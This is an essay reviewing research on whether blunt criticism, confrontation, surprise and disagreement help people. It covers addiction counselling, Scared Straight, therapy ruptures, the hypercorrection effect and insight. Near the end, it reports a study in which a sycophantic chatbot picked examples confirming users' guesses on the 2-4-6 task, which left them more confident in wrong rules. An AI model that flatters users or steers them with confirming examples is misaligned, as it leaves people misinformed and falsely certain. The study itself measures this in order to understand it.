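Listeners agreed most strongly after the moderate talk that the players needed to redirect their attention and change their approach. Staw and colleagues think moderate displeasure signals that the current performance isn't good enough, whereas fury makes people think about the coach. Kluger and DeNisi's idea is much the same, except that the distraction is the listener's self-esteem, not the critic's behaviour. One of the researchers, Peter de Goey, told DW in *How negativity motivates players* that the findings were "not a license to be a jerk", and advised managers who vent their frustration not to do it every time.

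### Who gains from criticism

People seem to want more criticism as they become more skilled. Finkelstein and Fishbach (2012), in *Tell Me What I Did Wrong*, found that novices sought and responded to positive feedback while experts sought and responded to negative feedback, in areas including language learning, environmental causes and the use of consumer products. In one of their studies, described in The Learning Scientists' *Two Myths about Feedback (and Why the Myths are Wrong)* (2016), American students of French chose between an instructor who would emphasise what they did right and one who would emphasise their mistakes and how to correct them. Beginners overwhelmingly preferred the first, and advanced students preferred the second.

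Finkelstein and Fishbach's explanation is that beginners are wondering whether to carry on at all, which praise helps to settle, while experts are already committed and want to know where more effort is needed. The French students' choices show what they wanted, which may not be what would have taught them most. The critical instructor on offer would also explain how to correct the mistakes, so an advanced student who chose that instructor was not asking for rudeness.

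Expertise probably makes people more willing to hear criticism and more selective about whom they hear it from. This selectivity may explain why Yaniv's better-informed students gave advice less weight than the others did (0.20 against 0.33). Their advisers were randomly chosen fellow students, and someone who knows more than most has good reason to discount a random peer's advice but might listen closely to a teacher.

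The effect of blunt feedback may also depend on the temperament of the people receiving it. Staw and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Gerben van Kleef and others in which teams did better under an angry leader than a cheerful one if their members were less agreeable or had a strong desire to understand the situation. A manager may know a team's temperament, but an adviser meeting someone for the first time generally doesn't know theirs.

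The effect of criticism also depends on what the listener believes about the critic's motives. In *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (2014), David Yeager and colleagues had teachers write critical comments on seventh-graders' essays as they usually would, then attached a note to each essay. Some notes explained that the teacher had high expectations and knew the student could meet them, and the others said only that the comments were there to provide feedback. Among Black students, 17% of those who got the neutral note chose to revise their essay, compared with about 70% of those who got the encouraging one. Among white students, the shares were 62% and 87%. These percentages are imprecise because the experiment had only 44 students, but a second experiment found that the encouraging note also improved the quality of the revised essays.

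The encouraging note left every criticism in place but ruled out one discouraging explanation for it, that the teacher thought little of the student. Black students have more reason to suspect this of a white teacher, and the effect was greatest among those who trusted their school least. Between friends of 20 years, the note might be unnecessary.

Critics tend to expect frankness to go badly. In *You Can Handle the Truth*, Emma Levine and Taya Cohen (2018) asked one group of people to be completely honest in all their conversations for three days, and asked others to predict what that would be like. The honest group enjoyed it more, and felt more connected to other people, than the predictors expected. This fits Abi-Esber and colleagues' finding that people underestimate how much others want feedback. But participants could be as tactful as they liked, so their honesty was not necessarily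 blunt. The results also concern how honest conversations feel, and a pleasant conversation may not improve the other person's work.

### Information, harshness and directness

Yaniv's third study, with 76 students, tested whether disagreement improves estimates when there is no knowledge behind it. A computer invented the advice by adding a fixed number of years to each student's own estimate or subtracting it. The students thought the advice came from other people and gave it an average weight of between 0.23 and 0.38, depending on how much they knew and how far it was from their own estimate. Their average error barely changed, from 65.6 years to 63.4. In the second study, where the advice was real people's estimates, the error had fallen by about 20%. People revised their estimates in both studies, but they became substantially more accurate only when the adviser might have known something.

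Riskin and colleagues isolated the effect of harshness by removing the useful information and keeping the insult, and performance fell. Together with Baron's results, this makes it unlikely that harshness is what helps when blunt feedback works. The coaches are the main evidence on the other side, and limited displeasure may well help by showing that the speaker is serious. But the speaker's seriousness is also information, and a coach could convey much of it by calmly telling the players that they will lose if they carry on like this.

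The effect of directness is harder to judge, because none of these experiments compared plain and softened versions of the same criticism without insults. An indirect argument for directness is that a manager can soften criticism so much that the employee misses the point, and a plain statement avoids that risk. The frank friend's warning that the savings would last two months was direct, specific and about the plan. Calling the plan foolish added nothing the accountant could act on, though it may have stopped her from taking the warning as a mild reservation.

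## Does confrontation help people change their behaviour?

Most people in the experiments on blunt feedback were already trying to do the task well. Someone who drinks too much, or who wants to walk out of a job on Friday, may not want to change course. Addiction treatment in the United States relied for decades on the idea that only a shock would persuade such people to change, so there is a long record of its results.

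*Confrontation* in counselling means giving clients direct feedback about the reality of their thoughts, feelings or behaviour. This definition covers two different practices. One is attacking the client's denial. *The Use of Confrontation in Addiction Treatment* (White and Miller, 2007) quotes a company medical director who told an executive to "shut up and listen" because "alcoholics are liars". The other is pointing out a discrepancy, for example by asking a client who reports two drinks a night why the family reports six. That client can answer the question and may learn something by trying, whereas any objection from the executive would have counted as more denial.

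### Why addiction treatment became harsh

In the 1940s and 1950s, the psychiatrist Harry Tiebout argued that alcoholism came from a malformed character. On this view, denial and other defences kept drinkers from seeing themselves accurately until they "hit bottom" and surrendered. A therapist could speed this up by breaking down the defences, while sympathy would leave them intact. White and Miller found no scientific support for a distinctive alcoholic personality. In one study, patients who showed more denial stayed in treatment longer and did better.

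The harshest methods came from Synanon, a community of recovering addicts that Charles Dederich founded in California in 1958. Its main ritual was the Game, a group session in which members attacked and ridiculed one another to strip away their pretences. By the mid-1970s, more than 500 American treatment programmes had copied Synanon. In 1967, Hazelden, an influential treatment centre in Minnesota, began putting patients in a "hot seat" while their peers assessed them against a list of 23 traits, 22 of them defects. Hazelden had disowned the approach by 1985, but 46% of treatment staff in a 2001 survey still agreed that "confrontation should be used more".

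White and Miller think confrontation lasted partly because clients' reactions seemed to justify it. Most people become defensive when somebody calls them a liar, and a counsellor who expects denial will take the defensiveness as proof of it and confront the client harder.

### What the trials found

White and Miller reviewed four decades of research and found no persuasive evidence that confrontation helped people with drug or alcohol problems. In a Norwegian clinic, 46 patients received the usual treatment with or without an intensive encounter group, and the two groups' drinking did not differ significantly six months later. In another trial, four times as many patients dropped out of a confrontational group as dropped out of behavioural therapy. Among 100 Canadian offenders, confrontational group therapy did no better overall than the institution's routine treatment, and those with low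 self-esteem reoffended more after it.

Miller helped develop the main rival to confrontation, so he was not a neutral reviewer. But other researchers ran most of these trials, and the results often contradicted their expectations. A more serious problem is that many of the trials compared whole programmes. In a trial with 137 older veterans in Dallas, patients in a supportive programme were more than twice as likely to be abstinent after a year as those in a programme that confronted them with past failures. The supportive programme also worked on self-esteem, which may have helped regardless of how the staff spoke to patients.

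Families have also used confrontation, in the form of an "intervention" in which relatives surprise the drinker with a prepared account of the harm done and ask the drinker to accept treatment. Early reports without control groups described remarkable success. Researchers later assigned 130 worried relatives and friends at random to one of three kinds of counselling. When they were trained in a behavioural approach, 64% of the drinkers entered treatment, compared with about 21% when they prepared for an intervention or were encouraged to attend Al-Anon, a support group for drinkers' families. However, 70% of the people preparing for an intervention never held one. The trial therefore shows that advising families to confront a drinker works poorly, but it provides much less evidence about what happens when they do.

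### The same feedback in two styles

*Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (Miller, Benefield and Tonigan, 1993) comes closer to isolating the effect of the counsellor's style. The researchers offered 42 problem drinkers a two-session check-up, in which the drinkers had their drinking assessed and learned how their results compared with other people's. They randomly assigned each drinker to an immediate check-up in a confrontational style, an immediate check-up in a client-centred style, or a waiting list.

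The same counsellors delivered both styles, which Miller and Rose describe in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*. In the confrontational style, counsellors tried to persuade clients that they needed to change, and challenged resistance whenever it arose. In the client-centred style, they listened, reflected back what they heard, and drew out the client's own worries about drinking. Clients in the client-centred group voiced about half as much resistance and about twice as many arguments for changing.

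Drinking fell by 57% overall within six weeks and was still down by that much a year later. Clients who were given an immediate check-up cut down significantly more than those on the waiting list. The reduction was 69% in the client-centred group and 41% in the confrontational group. For somebody who started at 40 drinks a week, that would mean about 12 a week after the client-centred approach and about 24 after the confrontational one. A difference that large would matter a great deal if it were real, but with so few clients it was not statistically significant.

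When the researchers coded the session tapes, they found that the more a counsellor had confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later (*r* = 0.65). This correlation, the study's best-known result, means that the two measures share about 42% of their variation (0.65²). If it is based on all 42 clients, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.43 to 0.80, and with fewer clients the interval would be wider.

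The researchers assigned clients to a style at random, so the style very probably caused the difference in resistance. How much each counsellor confronted each client was not random, so the correlation between confrontation and drinking may have another explanation. Clients with more severe problems may have argued more, provoked more confrontation, and gone on drinking for reasons unrelated to the counselling. Confrontation also stood out among several behaviours that the researchers had coded, which makes it more likely that the correlation is exaggerated. The randomised comparison of 69% with 41% is the best test of whether confrontation led to more drinking, and it was inconclusive.

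Two other studies make it somewhat more plausible that confrontation does harm. In one from 1985, counsellors switched back and forth between a directive and a supportive style within a session, and the client's resistance rose when they were directive and fell when they were supportive. The other randomly assigned problem drinkers to nine counsellors, who all delivered the same behavioural therapy. Supervisors ranked the counsellors by empathy before anyone knew the results. Six months later, all of the most empathic counsellor's clients had improved, compared with 25% of the least empathic counsellor's. The ranking was far from a perfect predictor, since only 33% of the fifth-ranked counsellor's clients had improved. Counsellors low in empathy are also not necessarily confrontational.

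*Motivational interviewing* grew out of this work. The counsellor tries to get clients to make the case for change themselves, which still involves some friction. According to NREPP's *Motivational Interviewing*, counsellors help clients recognise the gap between their current behaviour and their life goals, and do not confront resistance directly. Some counsellors who watched demonstrations called the method "actually very confrontational". White and Miller came to agree in one sense. They now treat confrontation as the goal of bringing clients face to face with their situation, and argue that an aggressive style is a poor way to reach it.

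By 2009, Miller and Rose had counted more than 200 trials of motivational interviewing, and several meta-analyses had found benefits for problems including drinking, drug use and diet. The average benefit was larger when counsellors added the method to another treatment than when they used it alone. In a trial with 1,726 people, four sessions of a version with feedback worked about as well as 12 sessions of either of two other treatments. APA Division 12's *Motivational Interviewing, Motivational Enhancement Therapy (MET), and MET plus CBT* gives the approach its "Strong Research Support" rating.

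The results for motivational interviewing are mixed. *Motivational Interviewing in Drug Abuse Services* (Miller, Yahne and Tonigan, 2003) found that adding a single session to the treatment of 208 drug patients had no effect on their drug use. In some large trials, the method worked at some clinics and failed at others. Most of this research compares motivational interviewing with no treatment or with other therapies, so it shows that counsellors often don't need to be harsh, but it doesn't measure how much harm harshness does.

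### Scared Straight

Confrontation was also popular as a way of preventing crime. In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began meeting teenagers who were in trouble, or seemed likely to be, and aggressively describing prison to them, often with exaggerated stories of rape and murder. The 1979 television documentary *Scared Straight* reported that 16 of 17 delinquents in the programme had stayed out of trouble for three months. More than 30 jurisdictions copied the programme.

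The documentary had no comparison group. *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) covers nine trials that had one, with 946 young people in total. In the seven trials whose figures the reviewers could combine, the visits multiplied the odds of offending (the number who offend divided by the number who don't) by about 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 2.36). If 30% of a group would have offended without the visits, the visits would raise that to about 42%.

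The New Jersey trial had the largest difference, but three of its 11 agencies had not followed the random assignment. When that trial is excluded, the visits still appear harmful, with an odds ratio of 1.47. The next table shows, for five of the trials, the share of each group that got into trouble again, as measured by arrests, police contacts or court records.

| Programme | What the teenagers experienced | Visited | Did not visit |
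|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Confrontation by prisoners | 41% | 11% |
| Michigan, 1967 | Tours of a reformatory, with no presentation reported | 43% | 17% |
| California | Confrontation, a tour and pictures of prison violence | 81% | 67% |
| Illinois | Frank account of prison life | 17% | 12% |
| Virginia | Locked in a cell, then confrontation | 41% | 39% |

How harsh a visit was does not predict its results very well. Petrosino and colleagues had suspected that the harshest presentations would backfire most, but dropped the idea when they noticed that one of the worst outcomes came from a visit that was only a tour. None of the trials collected data on why the visits might cause harm.

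A more recent meta-analysis, *Effects of Awareness Programs on Juvenile Delinquency* (Van der Put, Boekhout van Solinge and colleagues, 2021), casts doubt on whether the visits cause harm. It found practically no effect on delinquency (*d* = −0.02, where a negative number means more delinquency). It included 13 studies, some not randomised, and counted later follow-ups and young people's self-reports as well as official records. The level of confrontation made no detectable difference, although there were too few studies to rule one out. Petrosino and colleagues selected trials more strictly, so their review is the better guide to cause and effect, but neither review gives any reason to expect the visits to reduce crime.

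Van der Put and colleagues did find that the programmes improved attitudes towards crime (*d* = 0.46). In the California trial, the teenagers who had visited the prison did better than those who had not on all eight measures of attitude, but more of them were arrested within the year. In Illinois, parents, teachers and participants unanimously supported a programme that had, if anything, made matters worse. People can evidently be moved by a confrontation and sincerely recommend it without behaving any better afterwards.

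### Reactance

One explanation for such failures is *reactance*, the urge to restore a freedom that seems threatened. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the idea in the 1960s. If someone tells the accountant that she must not resign, she may want to resign even more, because staying would now mean giving in.

A drinker usually has some reasons to stop and some to carry on. When a counsellor argues for stopping, the drinker may defend the freedom to drink by giving the reasons to carry on. Miller and Rose add that people partly infer their own attitudes from what they hear themselves say, so a client who spends an hour defending drinking may leave more attached to it. Motivational interviewing tries to reverse this by having the client argue for change.

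Reactance is consistent with how resistance rose and fell within sessions. The link between resistance and later behaviour is less certain. In the check-up study, clients who resisted more drank more later, but those who voiced more arguments for change did not drink significantly less. Reactance also does not easily explain the result of the Michigan tour, where apparently nobody lectured the boys.

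Shame is another possibility. In a trial that White and Miller describe, judges randomly assigned some drunk drivers to hear from people whose lives a drunk driver had devastated. The speakers told their own stories without attacking anyone in the audience, but the offenders generally left feeling ashamed and humiliated. Attending made no difference to reoffending among first offenders, but those with more than one previous offence reoffended more often than similar drivers who had not attended.

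### When therapy goes wrong and recovers

Research on the relationship between therapist and client offers a better argument for friction. Therapists call a breakdown in this relationship a *rupture*. The therapist and client may disagree about the goals of treatment, stop working together on its tasks, or feel a strain in their bond. Some clients complain openly, and others withdraw. *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* recommends that therapists repair a rupture by inviting the client to discuss the problem, acknowledging the client's experience of it, and accepting at least part of the responsibility.

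A 2018 meta-analysis by Eubanks, Muran and Safran, which also appears in *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (2019), combined 11 studies with 1,314 patients. Patients whose ruptures were repaired did better than those whose ruptures were not (*r* = 0.29, or *d* = 0.62). In *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture*, Zilcha-Mano and Muran (2024) argue that repair could itself be a powerful cause of change. For example, a patient who expects every quarrel to end a relationship might learn a good deal from one that doesn't. Zilcha-Mano and Muran propose making repair the main work of therapy for some patients and leaving it out for others, but nobody has tested this yet.

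It may seem to follow that therapists should provoke a few ruptures in order to repair them. Let *R* be the average outcome after a repaired rupture, *U* the outcome after an unrepaired one, *N* the outcome with no rupture, and *p* the chance that a repair succeeds. Provoking a rupture pays only if

*p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × *U* > *N*.

Eubanks, Muran and Safran found that clients improve more after a repaired rupture than after an unrepaired one. This does not show that they improve more after a repaired rupture than with no rupture at all. Even if they do, the therapist may have to repair most ruptures to keep clients from doing worse on average. For example, if clients improve by 11 points after a repaired rupture, 5 after an unrepaired one and 10 with none, the therapist would have to repair five ruptures in six to match the average improvement without ruptures.

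Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (2018) raises the possibility that a repaired rupture is better than no rupture, because it describes the comparison group as including patients who had no rupture. But the published abstract mentions only unrepaired ruptures, and even a mixed comparison group could not separate the patients who had no rupture from those whose ruptures were unrepaired.

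By contrast, the first meta-analysis of ruptures themselves, *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues, 2026), found that more frequent or intense ruptures were associated with worse outcomes (*r* = −0.21). It included only four studies, with 301 clients, and did not examine repair. If the relationship is causal, the left-hand side of the inequality is smaller than *N* at therapists' usual rate of repair.

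These figures are all correlations, and clients who are already improving may find it easier both to make up with their therapist and to do well by the end of treatment. Experiments on training therapists in repair would be more informative. In the six studies that Eubanks, Muran and Safran found, such training had no significant effect on patients (*r* = 0.11, confidence interval −0.09 to 0.30). A client who found out that a rupture was deliberate would also have good reason to distrust the repair.

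Research on repairing ruptures between therapists and clients still gives therapists a reason not to avoid every disagreement. Honest advice will cause some ruptures, but an adviser who can repair them has less reason to fear giving it.

### What makes a challenge tolerable

The history of confrontation and the research on therapy both suggest that four conditions of a challenge matter, though researchers have not varied the conditions one at a time.

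People are probably more likely to listen to a challenge from someone with whom they have an established relationship. *The role of interpersonal coordination dynamics in alliance rupture and repair processes* reports that, across 295 studies, clients with a stronger working relationship with their therapist had better outcomes (*r* = 0.28). *Dropout and therapeutic alliance* (2010) reports that clients with a weaker relationship were more likely to drop out (*d* = 0.55), after which they cannot benefit from any challenge. Synanon's members lived together and supported one another as intensely as they fought. David Deitch, a leader of the movement that Synanon inspired, complained that elsewhere the Game had been reduced to a "verbal fistfight".

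Consent matters because it removes much of the threat to freedom. Practitioners of motivational interviewing ask permission before giving information or advice. The early communities took volunteers, but later programmes used the same techniques on prisoners, teenagers and people under court order to attend. Even at Synanon, consent was sometimes not fully voluntary, as when Dederich told a reluctant addict to obey or leave and mentioned that others who left had gone to jail.

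Whether an accurate observation is useful can depend on when it is made. In *Clinical consensus strategies to repair ruptures in the therapeutic alliance* (Eubanks, Burckell and Goldfried, 2018), 134 experts rated ways of handling ruptures between therapist and client. They favoured acknowledging the client's experience and exploring the rupture while it was happening. They generally thought that pointing out patterns in the client's behaviour would work less well during the rupture but would be effective in later sessions. The study collected the opinions of experienced therapists and did not follow any clients to see whether the advice worked.

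The adviser also needs some standing to challenge someone. Everybody in the early communities both gave and received confrontation, but when professionals took it over, they confronted clients who could not confront them back. Having had the same problem does not seem to be enough, since counsellors in recovery get neither better nor worse results than other counsellors. The accountant might accept hard questions about her savings from a friend who lets her ask the same questions in return, but resent them from a stranger who was once broke.

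## Does surprise help people learn or reach an insight?

Prison visits for teenagers and surprise "interventions" for drinkers, both meant to shock people into changing, mostly failed. Milder surprises may still help people learn. According to several theories of learning, people learn when something turns out differently from what they expected. If so, advice that never surprises people would teach them very little.

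### Why learning depends on being wrong

*Prediction error* is the gap between what a person expected and what happened. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, a review of research on how testing helps people learn, describes theories in which people learn more when their expectations were further off. For example, in the rule that Luo and colleagues fitted to their advisers, each outcome moves the expectation by a fraction α of the prediction error.

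Suppose the accountant expects her oldest friend to approve of her plans 90% of the time, and α is 0.2. If the friend approves (an outcome of 1), her expectation rises to 92%. If the friend objects (an outcome of 0), it falls to 72%, so the objection changes her expectation nine times as much as the approval.

This rule responds to every error, including those due to chance. If the friend approved and objected at random, the accountant would keep being surprised, and her expectation would rise and fall without becoming more accurate.

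She also wants to learn about her plan, and not just about her friend. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an objection should change her view of the plan:

odds that the plan is bad, after the objection = odds before × P(objection if the plan is bad) / P(objection if the plan is good).

Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the plan is bad, which is odds of 1 to 4. Her friend objects to 60% of bad plans and 5% of good ones, so she expects an objection 16% of the time. If one comes, the odds rise twelvefold to 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that the plan is bad. Now suppose that another friend is moody and objects to 16% of all plans, whatever their merits. That friend's objection would surprise her exactly as much, but the ratio is 1, and she should still think there is a 20% chance that the plan is bad. In theory, then, a surprising remark is useful when it is more likely if she is wrong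 than if she is right. (Random variation in advice might be useful for other reasons, such as letting errors cancel out.)

### Confident mistakes

When people get a simple fact wrong, they seem to learn the correct answer more easily if they were confident in their wrong one. *Predicting as a learning strategy* describes a 2001 experiment in which Butterfield and Metcalfe asked students trivia questions, had them rate their confidence in each answer, and then showed them the correct answers. In a retest five minutes later, the students remembered a correct answer better if they had been confident in their wrong one. Psychologists call this the *hypercorrection effect*, and several other research groups have since found it.

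Butterfield and Metcalfe suggested that a correction is more surprising to someone who felt sure of their answer, and that the resulting arousal helps them remember it. Later recordings of brain activity support this, because signs of surprise at the correct answer were associated with remembering it later. Alternatively, people may feel confident about subjects they already know something about, and that prior knowledge may make the correction easier to remember. Both explanations could be partly right.

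Surprise might help people remember false answers just as well as true ones. *Memory and truth* reports an experiment in which participants who had answered correctly sometimes received a false answer to learn instead. The researchers measured hypercorrection with a correlation called γ, which is based on pairs of questions where a participant remembered one supplied answer, forgot the other, and had been more confident about one question than the other. γ is the share of these pairs in which the participant remembered the answer to the question they had been more confident about, minus the share in which they remembered the other answer.

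When the supplied answers were true, γ averaged 0.29, which corresponds to a split of about 65% to 35%. When they were false, it averaged 0.11, or about 56% to 44%, which could have been chance. The difference between the two averages could also have been chance (*p* = 0.12), and the experiment had fewer than 30 participants, so it doesn't show that surprise helps people remember truths but not falsehoods.

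Whatever the mechanism, people need to be told the right answer. According to the review of testing research, telling them only whether they were right or wrong is not particularly helpful. If the accountant had been sure that her savings would last until spring, that certainty might help her remember the correct figure of two months.

### What agreeable examples leave out

People rarely look for this kind of surprise. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was that the numbers increased. Most people guessed something narrower, such as even numbers going up by two, then tested sets that fitted their guess, such as 8-10-12. Wason told them each time that the set fitted the rule, which made them more confident. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), only 6 of the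 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule, though 21 found it eventually. Those who more often tested sets that contradicted their guess tended to find it sooner.

Testing examples that fit a guess is often sensible, particularly when the target is rare. It fails when the guess is narrower than the truth, because every test then confirms the guess. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that an agreeable chatbot can put even a perfectly rational user in this position by choosing examples that fit what the user has said.

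Suppose that the true rule is "any even numbers". A user gives that rule a 30% chance and gives "even numbers going up by two" a 70% chance. Suppose also that one in ten sets of even numbers happens to go up by two. An unbiased source would draw its next example from the true rule, so nine times out of ten the example would rule out the user's favourite. On average, the user's confidence in the wrong rule would fall from 70% to about 10%. A chatbot that goes along with the user's guess instead supplies a set that goes up by two. If the user takes it for independent evidence, confidence in the wrong rule rises to

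0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 96%.

Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that if users state each guess with a probability equal to their confidence in it, and the chatbot then gives them examples drawn from that guess, the average belief across users does not change. Individual users become more certain, some of the right rule and some of a wrong one. The proof assumes that users do not realise how the chatbot chose the examples. A user who did realise would give them no weight.

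They tested this with 557 people online, using the rule that all three numbers must be even. Each participant saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then did the same after each of two more sets of numbers from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The chatbot had different instructions for each of five groups.

| What the chatbot did | Share who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random sets of even numbers | 29.5% |
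| Gave sets that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant, with no instructions about which sets to give | 11.8% |
| Gave sets that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Ran the game with no special instructions | 5.9% |

Participants were five times as likely to find the rule with random sets as with the default chatbot. Their confidence fell by 57 points with random sets and rose by 5 with the default chatbot. Most people who saw random sets still did not find the rule, but they at least learned that they did not know it.

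The group whose guesses the chatbot deliberately disproved is the most informative about friction. They did only slightly better than those who saw confirming sets, a difference that could have been chance, and found the rule about half as often as those who saw random sets. One possible reason is that a deliberate counterexample can be too narrow. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" might see 2-8-14, which disproves that guess but still fits "goes up by equal steps". A random set is likely to disprove several wrong rules at once. An adviser who always takes the opposite side also bases what they say on what the user thinks, which may limit the value of chatbots that counterargue by default.

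Flattery alone seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples, since participants who received praise did no worse than those with the default chatbot. The experiment was a five-minute game with nothing at stake, and people may respond differently when an example contradicts something they care about. But it is the most direct evidence that agreeable AI can prevent useful surprises, and that an AI can provide them without being rude or contrary.

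### Insight and the feeling of insight

Friction's defenders sometimes hope that a remark will do more than correct a fact, and will make the accountant see her whole situation differently. Psychologists who study problem solving call this *insight*. Someone who is stuck because they have the wrong picture of a problem suddenly sees it in a new way that leads to the solution. The *aha moment* is the feeling of suddenness, pleasure and certainty that often comes with insight.

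Solutions that arrive suddenly tend to be right. *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions* (Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues, 2016) found this in each of its experiments. Big Think's *‘A-ha!’ Moments vs. Analysis* gives the figures as 93.7% correct for solutions that participants attributed to insight and 78.3% for those attributed to analysis. In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, more than 400 people worked on three kinds of puzzle in which one answer had to fit several clues. They were right 63%, 38% and 63% of the time when they reported insight, and 38%, 19% and 34% when they reported analysis.

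Salvi and colleagues suggest that an insight reaches consciousness only once unconscious work is complete, whereas people reasoning step by step may guess when time is running out. If so, some of insight's advantage in accuracy comes from guesses that lower the score for analysis. The participants also reached these solutions themselves. An adviser who delivers an opinion in a startling way does not supply the unconscious work that made the sudden solutions accurate.

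The feeling of insight can also occur without restructuring. Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, gave 377 students four puzzles that involved moving matchsticks or coins, and asked for the first move they thought of. Aha moments were strongest in students whose first move was already correct. If aha moments came from restructuring, they should have been strongest in students who started out wrong and then found the solution. Wiley and Miller think people may report an aha because they are pleased with a solution or because it came easily, though they acknowledge that some students may have restructured the problem before describing a first move.

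More worryingly, an aha moment may make people more likely to believe a claim. In *The dark side of Eureka* (2020), Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues had 300 people judge whether statements were true, each with an anagram attached. People rated statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, even though solving it was no evidence for the statement. This happened with false statements too, and the effect was larger when people reported an aha moment (*d* = 0.63).

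The same group repeated the experiment with 3,000 people, using claims about life that nobody can prove (*Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, 2022). For example, participants saw "Free will is a powerful ____" with the scrambled letters "oinliusl", then rated the claim that free will is a powerful illusion. On a scale from 1 to 12, the average rating was 7.2 with an aha moment and 6.4 without one. The effect (*d* of about 0.24) was much smaller than in the first experiment. Some of it may also arise because people who already find a claim natural can guess its last word more easily, which makes an aha moment more likely.

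In a further experiment, participants who solved the anagram while reading the claim rated it 6.9 on average, while those who solved the anagram alone and saw the claim ten seconds later rated it 6.0. Laukkonen and colleagues conclude that the aha has to coincide with the claim to raise its rating. However, the second group also had no sentence to help them solve the anagram, so the delay may not fully explain the difference. Still, a chatbot that presented its advice as a series of revelations might well make bad advice more convincing.

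Insight in psychotherapy is less sudden. *Association Between Insight and Outcome of Psychotherapy* (2018) defines it as patients' understanding of how their past and present experiences are connected, what their relationships typically look like, and how their difficulties with other people relate to their feelings and symptoms. A patient might realise, over several months, that she expects every employer to treat her as her father did. The meta-analysis combined 23 results from 1,112 patients and found that those with more insight had better outcomes (*r* = 0.31, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.40).

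That correlation means insight and outcome share about 10% of their variation. It also varied a good deal between studies, with most of the true values estimated to lie between roughly zero and 0.6. Five of the results compared insight with how well the same session had gone, and only three compared it with a later outcome. Patients who are recovering for other reasons may find it easier to understand themselves. Even if insight does cause recovery, none of these studies required the insight to be surprising, so they are better evidence for helping people understand their lives than for startling them.

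### Agreeing too much

Surprise can come without disagreement. In a technique called *paradoxical thinking*, someone restates a person's view in an exaggerated or absurd form, hoping the person will draw back from it. A friend might ask the accountant, for example, why no sensible person has ever needed a salary.

Researchers developed paradoxical thinking for the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, where people often strongly resist arguments against their views. *The paradoxical brain* (Levy, Kluge and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of this technique and of ordinary contradiction. An interviewer using contradiction would ask a hawkish Israeli why the army often acts immorally, while one using paradoxical thinking would ask why it is an absolute fact, beyond all question, that the army is the most moral in the world.

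Hameiri, Porat and colleagues (2014), in *Paradoxical thinking as a new avenue of intervention to promote peace*, showed Israelis a long-running campaign of such messages around the 2013 general election. Participants became more conciliatory, especially those in the political centre and on the right, and were still more conciliatory a year later, which is an unusually durable effect. They also voted more for parties that favoured a peaceful resolution, though this finding relies on self-reports.

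A later comparison suggests that the technique suits people with firm views. In *Paradoxical Thinking as a Conflict-Resolution Intervention* (2018), Hameiri, Nabet and colleagues found that exaggeration made right-wing participants more open to other information, while messages that contradicted people's views tended to work better on centrists. They attributed the effects to surprise, a sense of threat to identity, and lower disagreement with the message. These occurred together, so it is hard to say how much surprise alone contributed. *Attitudes in an interpersonal context* adds that the exaggeration must not go too far.

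It is less obvious what information an absurd question gives people, since it contains no new fact about the army or the accountant's savings. It may show them an implication of their own reasoning that they hadn't considered, or they may simply not want to be associated with the caricature. The technique has an additional risk for an AI assistant, because users who are used to being agreed with might take the exaggeration as sincere support.

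Levy and colleagues warn that most attempts to improve relations between groups have had limited effects, and that small samples and selective publication have made these attempts look more effective than they are. This is a reason to be cautious about paradoxical thinking too.

### Allies who disagree and opponents who agree

Surprise is difficult to separate from disagreement in ordinary conversation. Americans expect members of their own party to agree with them and members of the other party to disagree, and they are usually right. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, separated surprise from disagreement by using a chatbot whose party and opinions they could set independently.

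The researchers recruited 1,983 US adults who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Each participant chose a political issue, described their position on it, and discussed it with a GPT-4.1 chatbot for up to four exchanges. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to speak as a member of the participant's own party (an ally) or the other party (an opponent), and to agree or disagree. The chatbot stayed civil in every case. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100. The researchers measured hostility between the parties as the difference between the two ratings, which averaged 47.5 points at the start.

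The next table shows how each group compared with participants who talked to an agreeing ally. Negative numbers mean less hostility or less satisfaction.

| Chatbot | Hostility, everyone | Hostility, those who recognised its stance | Hostility after a month or more | Satisfaction (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally who disagreed | −3.1 | −3.1 | −0.6 | −0.80 |
| Opponent who agreed | −5.3 | −6.1 | −1.2 | −0.28 |
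| Opponent who disagreed | −3.0 | −1.8 | −1.7 | −0.71 |

Both unexpected partners reduced hostility. The opponent who agreed mainly made people warmer towards the other party (by 4.3 points). The ally who disagreed mainly made them cooler towards their own (by 2.3 points), which narrows the gap without making anyone friendlier to the other side. Both partners had a clear effect on Democrats, but only the opponent who agreed had one on Republicans. Participants' opinions on the issue did not become more or less extreme in any group.

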